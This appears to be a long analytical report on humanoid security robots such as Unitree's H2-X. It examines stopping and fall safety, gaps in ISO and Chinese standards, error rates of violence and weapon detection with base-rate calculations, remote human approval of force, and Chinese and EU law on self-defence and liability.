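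A walking robot also can't stop instantly, even when everything works. In the simplest model of balance, a robot whose centre of mass is at height h and moves at speed v has to put a foot v ÷ √(g/h) ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest, where g is gravitational acceleration. For a height of 0.9 metres, this distance is 0.3 metres at a slow walk of 1 metre per second, so the robot needs one more step. At 3 metres per second the distance is 0.9 metres, about the limit of the robot's stride, so it will probably need several steps, and somebody may be standing where its feet have to land.

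*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* addresses this problem by keeping the humanoid in a work cell, with a light curtain across the open side and limits on the robot's route and speed. The sensors and safety controller use parts and methods that can meet the strictest industrial requirements. The study does not claim the same for the robot's own response to a stop command. A patrol route has no light curtain, so a robot guard would depend mainly on that uncertified response.

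### Crouching, falling and predicting a stop

An alternative to cutting the power is to switch to a second controller used only to bring the robot to rest. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the term "safe-stoppable envelope" for the conditions from which this controller can reliably stop the robot. A neural network learns to recognise when the robot is inside the envelope, and the robot is supposed to stay inside so that the stop button will work whenever somebody presses it.

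A controlled crouch would be a good way to end such a stop. Lowering the centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres would cut the energy of a later fall from about 620 to 340 joules, and would bring the head down before it could fall on anyone. But the robot needs working legs, power and a moment to crouch, and it may have none of these after a violent shove.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tested how often a stop succeeds. The system, Safe-Stop, uses one whole-body controller to stop the robot during any task, and two estimators of whether a stop is still possible. If they indicate that it isn't, the robot switches to a controller for falling, because forcing it to stay upright during a fast run or jump can end worse than a controlled fall. In simulation, a Unitree G1 reached a stable stand from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting positions not used in training.

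Safe-Stop's 3.6 percent failure rate is a strong research result, but it falls far short of the standard for an industrial emergency stop. DGUV calls for safety functions at performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that had to stop once a day and failed 3.6 percent of the time would fail about 1,500 times per million hours. This comparison is rough. Safe-Stop might fail less often on a patrol, because many of the starting positions came from more demanding motions, but the simulation also didn't include anyone pushing the robot, which could cause more failures.

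The prediction is cautious. It wrongly classified as safe 3.89 percent of the positions from which the robot couldn't stop, and the robot was able to stop from 99.78 percent of the positions classified as safe. If both figures describe the same set of positions, it must also have classified as unsafe about a third of those from which the robot could have stopped. An unnecessary fall means a repair when the robot is alone in a laboratory, but in a crowd it could injure someone. Both estimators learn from the robot's own movement, not from where people are standing. SafeFall, the controller that softens a fall, has the same limitation.

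Emergency stops pose a problem on robot guards that they don't pose in factories. DGUV requires them to be easy to reach so that anyone in trouble can use them, but an attacker could also use one to stop the guard. Hiding or locking the button would prevent this, but it would leave a wrongly seized bystander with no way to get free. A remote button in a control room avoids both problems only while the radio link works and someone is watching.

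The right way to stop also depends on what the robot is holding. If it freezes while gripping a man's wrist, he stays trapped. If it lets go while bracing against him, it may fall forwards onto him. The published tests start with a robot moving alone, so they don't show which is safer.

### Where the rules stood in late 2026

None of the main standards sets requirements for a robot that touches people against their will. Several exclude such robots outright, and the others cover other subjects.

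The contact limits were written for factory robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, published in February 2025, does not apply to law enforcement, service robots or places open to the public. ISO also restricts ISO/TS 15066 to industrial robots, though it says the principles can be useful elsewhere. The maker of a security robot can use the same limits but can't claim that the robot meets the standard. The limits may also change, because work on a new project covering them, ISO/AWI 15066-1, began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a page from the German standards institute DIN.

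ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, is the closest match for a robot guard in a shopping centre. The edition in force dates from 2014. Its replacement entered the final approval stage on 24 July 2025, and ISO still listed it there in June 2026. The draft that went to a vote, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has clauses on stopping, stability, force control and collisions, all of which are relevant to a humanoid guard. It excludes "military or public force application robots".

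"Public force" most naturally means the police and other state agencies. On that reading, the draft standard would cover a private company's humanoid guard but not an identical robot used by the police. It also applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is covered, so the H2-X's maker could bring it within scope by including rescue among its intended uses.

Even if the draft covered the robot, it would not settle how hard the robot may grip someone. The draft defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits. This makes sense for a robot that helps a patient out of bed, but the manufacturer of a robot guard could permit a hold that the person being held has refused.

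ISO 25785-1 is the first safety standard for robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it in June 2026 as a committee draft, an early stage with more votes to come. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a parts supplier with a seat on the working group. That timetable suggests publication around mid-2028.

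The draft covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It might apply to a humanoid patrolling a locked warehouse, but would not apply to one in a station or a shopping street. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated guard, even in the warehouse.

Standards bodies know about these gaps. In September 2025, a study group at the engineers' association IEEE published its final report on humanoids (Oitzman, 2025, *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*). IEEE (2025) found that most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stable without power. The group worked for 18 months and produced a roadmap, not a standard. Prather's main requests in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* include new test methods for stability and falling. *Safety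 Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that standards lag behind the technology.

A test standard for legged robots has since come out. iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes it as a way to measure how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. That would help a buyer compare patrol robots, but it doesn't measure how safe they are for people nearby.

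China is moving faster. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with safety governance among the subjects (Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026)). The first six national standards have been published and take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily reported in November that they mostly set minimum performance levels. For example, a humanoid should walk at 1 metre per second or faster on flat ground and pick up rigid objects with one arm at least 90 percent of the time. That success rate is a reasonable minimum for sorting parcels, but it is too low for a guard that has to take away a knife.

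The six standards also recommend that a humanoid approach people at no more than 0.5 metres per second, which the newspaper called a safety red line. In the two-mass model, a rigid 70-kilogram robot walking into someone's chest at that speed would exert about 400 newtons, well above ISO's limit of 280. Padding and yielding joints could reduce the force, so a maker should measure it instead of relying on the speed alone.

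The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which is binding, applies from 20 January 2027, and changes to the AI Act's timetable do not delay it, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The same article reported in September that ISO had published none of five relevant texts on humanoids and legged mobile robots.

The missing texts matter because European regulators presume that a machine meets the corresponding legal requirements if it follows a standard the EU has formally recognised. CEN (2025), the European standards committee, matched its edition of ISO 10218-2 to the old Machinery Directive, and that standard also excludes robot guards. The 2024 draft of ISO 13482 has an annex matching it to the new regulation. Until a recognised standard covers humanoids in public places, a company selling a robot guard in Europe will have to argue that it is safe using the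 company's own risk assessment. If the robot is designed to hold people, the company will have to justify the force it uses without a published limit to cite.

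## How a robot would recognise an attack and respond

A robot guard in a shopping centre might see a man ten metres away raise his arm towards a woman, with something dark in his hand. He could be about to stab her or photograph her. Unitree hasn't explained how the H2-X would tell the difference, so the best evidence comes from software designed to detect violence and weapons in video. This software now recognises obvious violence well but often mistakes the victim for the attacker.

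### Noticing a raised arm

Transport for London tested AI cameras at Willesden Green station between October 2022 and September 2023. It wanted them to detect aggression but was "unable to successfully detect" it, according to its report on the trial, quoted in Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers*. Instead, the system used a very simple rule and alerted staff when someone raised their arms. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* reported that this sometimes caused false alarms, and noted that people also raise their hands to surrender. The system could therefore mistake someone surrendering for an attacker. Slashdot repeated WIRED's count of more than 44,000 alerts of all kinds, including fare dodging. Staff received 19,000 of them in real time, or about 52 a day at one station.

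Newer software interprets the whole scene. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) asked AI models whether a security operator would need to look at each of 799 clips, mostly from films and the web. A single model that received both picture and sound achieved the best F1 score, 0.968. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real incidents the system catches), and a perfect score is 1.

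This is the most encouraging result for robot guards, but 499 of the clips showed violence and only 300 were harmless. If precision and recall were equal, the model wrongly flagged about 16 of the harmless clips, or 5 percent. Almost every encounter in a shopping centre is harmless, so the same rate there would mean constant false alarms.

Sound helped a little, but it would be more useful for detecting a gunshot than for the man and woman, because the detector picked up 76 percent of the shootings a human annotator had heard but only 25 percent of the fights.

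### Telling a knife from a phone

The robot next has to identify the object. If its camera produces a picture 1,920 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, a knife blade 20 centimetres long and 2 centimetres wide takes up about 19 by 2 pixels at ten metres and 96 by 10 at two metres. The robot can learn a lot by walking closer, although a blade pointing straight at the camera will still be hard to see.

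The weapon detector in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reached 94.3 percent precision and 90.2 percent recall on 2,191 new images, so it missed about one weapon in ten. Four in five of those images contained a weapon. Its precision would be much lower in a shopping centre, where phones would outnumber knives by thousands to one. The detector raises an alarm only after it detects a weapon in several video frames. This removes momentary errors, but a phone that looks like a knife may do so for many frames and still cause a false alarm.

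A person's posture can help a robot tell a gun from a harmless object. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025), a detector mistook a student's book for a gun until the researchers added information about body position.

Results outside the laboratory are mixed. The official French evaluation of AI cameras at the Paris Olympics, on the government site Vie publique, rated them broadly satisfactory at detecting intrusions and crowd density but uneven at detecting firearms. It rated them very unsatisfactory at detecting people who had fallen to the ground, which is how a robot might first come across a victim.

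### Working out who is attacking whom

A robot that recognises a knife must still work out who needs protection. *A3Bench* (Baker, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 model configurations on 15,004 multiple-choice questions about who did what to whom in short clips. The best scored 47 percent, while people scored 83.5 percent. On average, the models labelled 37 percent of victims and 32 percent of bystanders as aggressors. A robot that seized whoever its model labelled the aggressor could restrain a stabbing victim while the attack continued.

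Those averages include some weak, older models, and the newest commercial model in the test was GPT-5.1. The best models of late 2026 may do much better, but a buyer would need to see them tested. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. One model's "thinking" version scored 39 percent, while its ordinary version scored 47 percent.

The models also misjudged harmless behaviour. When Baker and colleagues asked four of the stronger models whether behaviour was socially appropriate, most judged about 78 to 90 percent of the aggressive clips correctly, but only about 60 percent or fewer of the harmless ones. Even people find play fighting hard to judge. Mokhtari and colleagues let their human annotators answer "unsure" in such cases, and a robot guard needs the same option. When unsure, it could ask the woman whether she is all right.

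An arrest is harder still, because it involves real force. Baker and colleagues settled disputes about roles by asking who started the aggressive action. By that rule, a store detective who grabs a shoplifter could count as the aggressor, and so could a woman who hits back if the camera missed the first blow. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) found that models also confuse assaults with fights, so a robot might not detect whether there is a victim to protect.

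*EgoSafe* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the footage closest to a robot's own view, with 250 staged incidents filmed in the first person with a phone. GPT-5 scored 74.6 out of 100 for its reasoning about them, while people scored 89.9. The gap is approximate because GPT-5 also graded the models' answers, including its own, and the people answered multiple-choice questions. A robot's camera shakes when the robot walks, and much more when someone shoves it, and camera shake cut the best open model's score from 68 to 48.

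### Accuracy in an unfamiliar place

A violence detector that is very accurate on footage like its training clips can do badly on other footage. In *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance*, Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues (2026) trained small violence detectors on one collection of clips and tested them on two others. The table gives the accuracy of one design.

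| Training footage | New clips from the same collection | Clips from the other two |
|---|---|---|
| SCVD (city cameras) | 99.4% | 63–64% |
| RWF-2000 (fights and non-fights) | 82.8% | 68–70% |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | 96.7% | 61–63% |

RWF-2000 has equal numbers of fights and non-fights, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Training on all three collections raised overall accuracy to 93.5 percent, but accuracy on RWF-2000 remained at 82.8 percent. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) found that large general-purpose models also did worse on RWF-2000 than on Real-Life Violence Situations.

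Detectors of "unusual" behaviour transfer even less well to new places. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random unusual frame as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) measured an average of 0.704 in familiar scenes and 0.499 in new ones. That detector was deliberately simple, but the more elaborate one in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reached only about 0.56 on unfamiliar footage. A buyer should therefore ask for results from the building where the robot will work. Many "unusual" events are also harmless, such as a bicycle on a footpath.

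### Why most alarms would be false

Even a detector far better than these would raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 is an attack, and the robot flags 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless encounters. In a million encounters, it would flag 99 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless encounters, so only about 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

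In general, if p is the share of encounters that are attacks, s the share of attacks the robot catches and f the share of harmless encounters it flags, the share of alarms that are real is:

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

| Attacks among encounters | Attacks caught | Harmless encounters flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1% |
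| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.001% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 50% |

Cutting false alarms improves the result greatly, even if the robot then misses one attack in ten, whereas catching every attack barely changes it. As the last row shows, the odds also improve if the robot looks for attacks only after someone presses a panic button or shouts for help, because an attack is much more likely then.

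The 1 percent false-alarm rate has to apply to a whole encounter. A robot that checks ten frames a second for ten seconds has 100 chances to make a mistake. If errors in different frames were independent, it would have to flag no more than about 0.01 percent of harmless frames to stay within that rate. With the 5 percent error rate estimated for the film and web clips, only about 1 alarm in 550 would be real.

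A 2024 trial of weapons scanners in the New York subway had a similar problem, though the machines scanned passengers instead of interpreting video. Lilley (2024) reported 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.3 percent, in *AI-powered weapon scanners fail pilot program in New York City subways*. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the police declined to say whether the knives were illegal or just pocket tools, so some of the correct detections may not have involved a threat.

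### Second checks and the Baltimore false alarm

A second check can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. An independent detector with the same accuracy would reduce the 99 real and 9,999 false alarms to 98 real and 100 false, so about half of the remaining alarms would be real. But a phone that sets off a false alarm in one camera program may well set one off in another. If the second detector rejected only 80 percent of the false alarms, about 2,000 would remain and only 1 alarm in 21 would be real.

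A person can use knowledge the robot lacks, such as who the store detective is. If a remote guard confirmed 95 percent of real attacks and rejected 95 percent of false alarms, about 94 real and 500 false alarms would get through, so roughly one in six of those alarms would be real. The guard would have to reject 99 percent of the false alarms for about half to be real.

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, already have people check automated alerts. Their Omnilert system searches camera images for guns, and trained staff validate or cancel each alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The Banner reported that the system had sent thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police, a share close to the result of the worked example.

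On 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled it within two minutes. The principal missed the cancellation and reported the alert to a school police officer at 7:17. Police arrived at 7:23 and drew their guns on the student. A company spokesperson said the lighting made the bag look like a gun, while the state's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand.

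The human check worked, but fifteen people had received the alert and one of them acted on it anyway. Less than three weeks later, police searched another school in the county, Parkville High School, after a second alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. If a remote guard cancels a robot's alarm, the cancellation has to stop the robot and reach everyone who received the alarm.

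### Choosing a response

The robot has options between doing nothing and fighting. It can start with one that would do little harm if the man is only holding a phone, and escalate as the evidence of an attack gets stronger.

If a response prevents harm B in a real attack and causes harm H in a false alarm, it does more good than harm only if the share of alarms that are real is greater than H ÷ (H + B). The table shows how quickly this required share rises with H, using assumed values of H as a percentage of B.

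| Response | What a mistake could do | Assumed H | Real alarms needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert a guard | Waste time, or bring armed police | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Speak | Embarrass or frighten someone | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stand between | Separate a parent and child, or fall on someone | 2% | 2% |
| Block | Keep a victim from escaping | 5% | 5% |
| Hold | Injure someone, or hold the victim for the attacker | 25% | 20% |
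| Strike | Cause serious injury or death | 100% | 50% |

When 1 alarm in 100 is real, the robot is justified only in alerting a guard and speaking. If holding someone stops only half of real attacks, B is halved, and the probability of a real attack needed to justify holding them rises from 20 to 33 percent. The legal tests of necessity and proportionality may be stricter than this calculation, which also leaves out any injury to the attacker.

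An alert would do much more harm than assumed if armed police treated it as a confirmed threat, so the robot should send the picture and say "possible knife", not "knife attack". Speaking is often the most useful next step because the person's response provides new evidence. If the robot says "Please show me what you're holding" and the man turns his phone round, the incident is over. An attacker may ignore the request or run, but so may a deaf or frightened person.

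### Approval by a remote guard

A human decision may take too long to protect a victim. A man five metres from the woman reaches her in about three seconds at walking speed, or just over one second at a run. If the radio link adds half a second and the remote guard needs four seconds to understand the picture, permission to block or hold him will come too late. The guard would have plenty of time to respond to a quarrel that builds up over a minute.

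A sensible compromise is to let the robot raise an alert, speak and move closer by itself while the remote guard looks at the picture, and to require the guard's approval before it holds anyone. Some attacks will succeed that a faster robot might have stopped, but this seems acceptable while models misclassify so many victims as aggressors. An autonomous robot could step between two people sooner, but it would need a far lower false-alarm rate than any of these systems has shown, and a safe way to move among people.

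The number of robots one person can watch depends on how many alarms they raise. If each robot observes 125 encounters an hour and flags 1 percent of them, eight robots, the number at which supervision began to pay for itself in the cost estimate, would raise ten alarms an hour. At 30 seconds per check, those alarms would occupy the guard for five minutes of each hour, so a real attack would have about a 1 in 12 chance of having to wait behind another alarm. With 30 robots, the chance would be almost 1 in 3. Alarms also come in clusters, because one fight can trigger alarms from several robots.

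Boredom may be a bigger problem than workload. In ten hours, the guard watching eight robots would see 100 alarms, of which about one would be a real attack, and could easily start rejecting alarms out of habit. If only one encounter in a million were an attack, the guard would see a real one about every 1,000 hours. Supervisors could mix in test alarms with known answers to check that the guard is still paying attention.

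The robot also needs a rule for when the connection fails. If it could use force while disconnected, a dead spot in a car park or an attacker with a jammer could remove the human check when it was most needed. It would be safer for the robot to keep recording and speaking and sound its own alarm, without starting any new physical contact. If it were already holding someone, it would have to release them without falling.

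### Knowing when to stop

The reason for intervening can disappear within a second. The man may drop the knife, the woman may get away, or a human guard may arrive. If the robot keeps holding the man after that, it becomes the main danger, and his attempts to breathe or protect his arm may look like resistance.

Even people don't always agree on when an incident ends. Mokhtari and colleagues compared the times that two annotators marked on 20 violent clips. The time both marked was typically 78 percent of the time marked by at least one of them, but only 18 percent in the worst case, although both could replay the footage.

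One safeguard is to give every hold a short time limit, perhaps five seconds, after which the robot lets go unless the remote guard renews permission. This might free an attacker too early, but it would keep a software error from trapping someone indefinitely.

### Whether a robot can afford to wait longer

A human guard who sees someone raise a dark object may strike because he fears for his life. If the person threatens only the robot, it can wait, ask him to put the object down and walk close enough to see it clearly, because at worst the owner loses a machine. Waiting and checking could prevent some of the mistakes that frightened people make, such as hurting a man who is holding a phone.

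A calm robot's advantage over a frightened guard mostly disappears when a man threatens someone else. If he is 2 metres from a woman and lunges at 4 metres per second, he reaches her in half a second, and the robot has no more time to respond than the guard would. Owners may also want to protect an expensive machine, so a manufacturer would have to make sure the robot doesn't use force to defend itself.

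Waiting helps only if the robot changes its assessment as it sees more, and a robot that is already certain the phone is a knife has no reason to do so. Chen and colleagues compared how confident people and models were with how often they were right. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, people scored 19.9, GPT-5 scored 28.5, and the open models scored between 48 and 92.

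## What the law allows and who answers for harm

A security guard in China has little more legal power over other people than an ordinary citizen. The law gives rights of defence to people, so a robot guard has no such rights of its own. If a robot injures someone by mistake, the injured person has to claim compensation from those who made, sold, owned or controlled it.

### What a Chinese guard may do

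China's main rules for guards come from a State Council regulation that took effect on 1 January 2010. ICoCA, an association that oversees private security companies, still calls it a cornerstone of the country's policy. The regulation covers gate duty, patrols and bodyguards, according to *Regulations on Security Services* (2009), a summary by the law firm Troutman.

*Regulation on the Administration of Security and Guarding Services* (2009), a guide from the inspection company SGS, sets out what guards may do. They can check identity documents, record vehicles and goods passing the gate, patrol, monitor the site and call the police. They may not restrict anyone's freedom, search people's bodies, beat or humiliate them, or take their property. SGS also lists abuses that preceded the regulation, including reported body searches of more than 7,000 employees at a shoe factory in Shandong between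 2005 and 2008.

Guards must also promptly stop illegal acts on their site, and call the police if they can't. This duty is hard to reconcile with the ban on restricting anyone's freedom. A guard can shout at a thief or stand in the doorway, but needs some other legal basis to hold him. Self-defence law provides one, and so does the Criminal Procedure Law, which lets any citizen seize a person caught committing a crime and hand them to the police.

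The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Penalties for Violations* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers offences too minor for the criminal courts. A guard who unlawfully detains or searches someone normally faces 5 to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 2,000 yuan. When a company breaks this law, the police can also punish the managers directly responsible, so a manager who ordered robots to detain people could not simply blame the machines.

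### Whether a robot needs a licence

To get a guard's certificate, a person must be a healthy Chinese citizen over 18 who has finished junior high school, passed a police-run examination and given their fingerprints. A robot can't qualify, so the authorities would probably treat it as equipment, like a camera, which a licensed company may use without a certificate for each unit.

A security company in China needs its own licence and at least 1 million yuan of registered capital. For armed escort work, such as guarding cash in transit, it needs 10 million yuan and must be at least 51 percent state-owned, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. China already regulates security firms more strictly when their guards carry guns, and could do the same for firms whose robots can hold people.

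A business with its own guards may use them only on its own property, so its robot could not chase a thief down the street. A family that keeps an H2-X at home isn't selling security services, so it probably needs no licence, but the laws on detention and injury still apply to the family.

Treating the robot as equipment also removes a safeguard. Guards have a legal right to refuse an illegal order without losing their job or pay. A robot will carry out an order to search a worker unless someone has programmed it not to.

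### Self-defence, necessity and proportionality

Article 20 of China's Criminal Law allows "justifiable defence", the use of force to stop an unlawful attack on oneself or someone else. Under Article 181 of the Civil Code, the defender doesn't have to pay for the attacker's injuries. The country's highest court, chief prosecutors and police ministry explained the criminal rule in guidelines issued on 28 August 2020.

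Conventus Law (2020) summarises the conditions for claiming defence. An unlawful attack must be under way, and the defender must direct the force at the attacker to protect someone or something. The attack doesn't have to be a crime, and it can threaten freedom or property as well as life. Someone who deliberately provokes an attack to hit back can't claim defence.

Lawyers judge the amount of force by two tests. Force is necessary if nothing milder would stop the threat in time, and proportionate if the harm it does isn't excessive for the threat. If a robot can protect a woman by closing a door between her and a man with a knife, breaking his arm is unnecessary. If the only way to stop a man running off with a phone is to throw him headfirst onto concrete, the throw is necessary but disproportionate.

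Chinese criminal law allows considerable force in defence against an attack. Excessive defence is a crime only if the force clearly went beyond what was necessary and also killed or seriously injured the attacker. Article 20 removes even this limit for defence against murder, robbery, kidnapping and other violent crimes that seriously endanger someone's safety. Under the somewhat stricter Civil Code, a defender who exceeds the necessary limit and causes undue harm must pay some compensation.

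A person who broke the arm of someone attacking with a knife would therefore probably owe the attacker nothing. That protection doesn't cover someone who mistakes a phone for a knife and breaks the holder's arm, because there was no attack to stop. Chinese lawyers call this imagined defence. An honest mistake may spare the defender prosecution, especially if the injury isn't serious, but the defender usually still has to pay compensation. The law allows considerable force against real attacks, so the main legal risk of a robot guard comes from false alarms.

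Courts must also consider the two sides' relative strength and the defender's situation at the time, which helps a frightened guard who hits too hard. A company can't claim that its robot was frightened, and the robot may be stronger than the person it seizes, so a court could reasonably expect more restraint from the company.

A person seized by a robot also has rights. If the robot wrongly grips a man's wrist and he breaks its fingers to get free, he could argue that he was defending his freedom, and the company might have to pay for the repair.

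### Whether a robot can act in defence

China's guidelines on justifiable defence describe it as a right of citizens, according to Xinhua's *China further clarifies application of justifiable defense* (2020). A robot is not a citizen, and the law doesn't recognise it as having aims of its own, so a court would have to examine what the people behind it knew and intended.

The legal position is fairly simple for a teleoperated robot. An operator who sees a stabbing on the screen and steers the robot into the attacker's path is defending the victim, much as a passer-by might with a chair. The same should be true if the software suggests holding the attacker and the operator agrees after checking the screen.

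An autonomous robot may respond to an attack that nobody knows about. The owner's best argument is that they set the robot up to protect people and that it uses force only during an attack, so the force would come at the right time even though the owner decided on it weeks earlier. A prosecutor could reply that the owner had also decided weeks earlier to accept the robot's mistakes, without seeing any of the people it would seize.

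Different rules apply to rescues. Under Article 184 of the Civil Code, anyone who voluntarily rescues a person in an emergency is not liable for injuring that person during the rescue. A passer-by who shoved a child out of the path of a car, as the H2-X does with the dummy in Unitree's video, would be protected. A company paid to supply a rescue robot might not count as a volunteer. If the robot knocked over a bystander on the way, whoever created the danger, perhaps the driver, would normally have to pay under Article 182, unless the robot's response was improper or excessive.

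### Traps and guard dogs

Owners have long used traps and dogs to guard property in their absence, and American courts have ruled on several traps. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a couple wired a shotgun to a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse, and it shot a trespasser in the leg. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award, on the principle that owners can't use a device to do what they have no right to do in person.

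California's Supreme Court went further in *People v. Ceballos* (1974). A man had set a pistol to fire when someone opened his garage, and it hit a teenager who was trying to get in. The court upheld the man's conviction for assault and rejected an older rule that a trap was lawful whenever its owner could lawfully have fired in person. It reasoned that a person who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas a trap fires regardless, and that traps endanger children and firefighters as well as burglars.

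A robot's owner can answer that a machine with a camera can tell a firefighter from a burglar, give a warning, and use much less force than a gun. This argument is strong if the robot recognises people reliably, but much weaker if its software often mistakes victims for aggressors, as happened with the models Baker and colleagues tested.

China punishes people for setting some kinds of traps even if no one is hurt. Under the Penalties Law, installing an electrified net without approval can bring up to five days' detention, or 10 to 15 days in serious cases. The law also punishes someone who sets a dog on a person as severely as someone who beats them, while an owner who only fails to restrain a dog usually faces a fine of up to 1,000 yuan. By analogy, an operator who orders a robot to seize an innocent man would face the heavier penalty, and a company that was careless with the robot's settings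 would face the lighter one.

Britain's Guard Dogs Act 1975 offers a model for regulators. It requires a handler to be on the premises and in control of the dog, unless the dog is tied up. A similar rule for robots would put a person close enough to free someone the robot caught by mistake. It would also stop one supervisor from covering several sites remotely, which could eliminate the savings that make robots attractive.

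### A joke mistaken for an attack

Suppose a man in a Chinese shopping centre pretends to stab a friend with a rolled-up umbrella. A robot guard grips his forearm, he twists away in fright, and the bone breaks. His treatment and lost wages come to 60,000 yuan. There was no attack, so nobody can claim justifiable defence. The table shows whom he could sue and gives the EU position for comparison.

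| Possible defendant | In China | In the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's maker | Liable for a defect, even if it took care | Same, and the importer is liable too if the maker is outside the EU |
| Software supplier | Liable if careless; product liability is uncertain | Liable for defective software as a manufacturer |
| Security company | Liable for its employees' mistakes and its own carelessness | Depends on national law, unless it substantially modified the robot |
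| Property owner | Liable if it neglected visitors' safety | Depends on national law |
| Remote operator | Employer normally pays | Depends on national law |

The man can claim compensation for a defective robot from either the maker or the seller. If the seller pays for a defect that the maker caused, it can recover the money from the maker. He has three years to sue, but guard companies need to keep their recordings for only 30 days, so he should ask for the robot's video and logs immediately.

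Proving the defect would be the hardest part of the claim. China's Product Quality Law treats an unreasonable danger as a defect. The maker could argue that no software understands every joke and that human guards misread people too. The man could reply that the robot should have spoken first. A robot that grabs someone at every alarm would be hard to defend as reasonably safe when most alarms are false.

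Unitree asks people to use the H2-X safely and in a friendly manner. That request might help the company avoid liability if an owner used the robot recklessly. It would help less if the robot hurt someone while intervening against an attacker, because the launch video promotes the robot for that use.

It is less clear whether a separate software supplier is liable without fault. The Civil Code's product rules refer to manufacturers and sellers but don't specify whether software alone is a product. If the software came with the robot, the man would normally sue the robot's maker, which could then try to recover the money from its supplier. If the security company had installed different software itself, the robot's maker could argue that the defect arose after the sale.

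The claim against the security company depends on who decided to hold the man. SGS explains that an employer must compensate anyone injured in the course of a guard's work, and can recover the money from the guard only for intentional acts or gross negligence. If a remote operator who counts as a guard approved the hold, the company would pay. It probably could not recover the money from an operator who made a wrong decision in four seconds from a blurred picture, but approving every alarm without looking might count as gross negligence.

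If the robot acted by itself, the man would probably have to prove that the company was careless, for example in allowing the robot to hold people in a crowd or ignoring earlier false alarms. His claim would have been easier if a human guard or a guard dog had broken his arm. The keeper of an animal is liable without proof of fault, though a court can reduce the compensation if the victim was grossly negligent.

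A court could make his claim easier by treating robot guarding as an ultra-hazardous activity, which also carries liability without fault. But a slow patrol robot has little in common with the Civil Code's examples, which include nuclear facilities, aircraft, explosives and high-voltage work. The rule for animals is a closer match, since a dog also moves by itself and can misjudge people, but it applies only to animals. Lawmakers would do better to write a rule for robots than to leave courts to extend one of these rules.

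The shopping centre has to take reasonable care of its visitors' safety. Its position would be weak if it had kept the robot on duty despite knowing about earlier false alarms. A court might also consider the joke when dividing the cost. If it held the man 10 percent responsible, he would receive 54,000 yuan. If it divided that sum 60 to 40 between the maker and the security company, they would pay 32,400 and 21,600 yuan.

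The Xiangyang museum case could have tested some of these arguments, but it ended in a settlement. Without the robot's logs and the operator's training records, an injured person can hardly tell whether a defect or an operator's mistake caused the injury.

### The same injury in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive would help the man obtain that evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If he presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, which could include logs and test results. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that a defect is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption.

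The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defective recognition model caused the injury, the man could claim the full amount from either the model's supplier or the robot's maker. A security company that substantially modified the robot without the maker's involvement, perhaps by retraining it to hold people, could become liable as a manufacturer.

Courts have to consider how a company presented its product and how people could be expected to use it. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they also consider whether it failed to do so. A robot sold as a guardian could therefore lead to claims from people it wrongly seized and from people it failed to protect. Failure-to-protect claims would be harder to win, because a victim would need to show that the robot should have been able to stop the attack.

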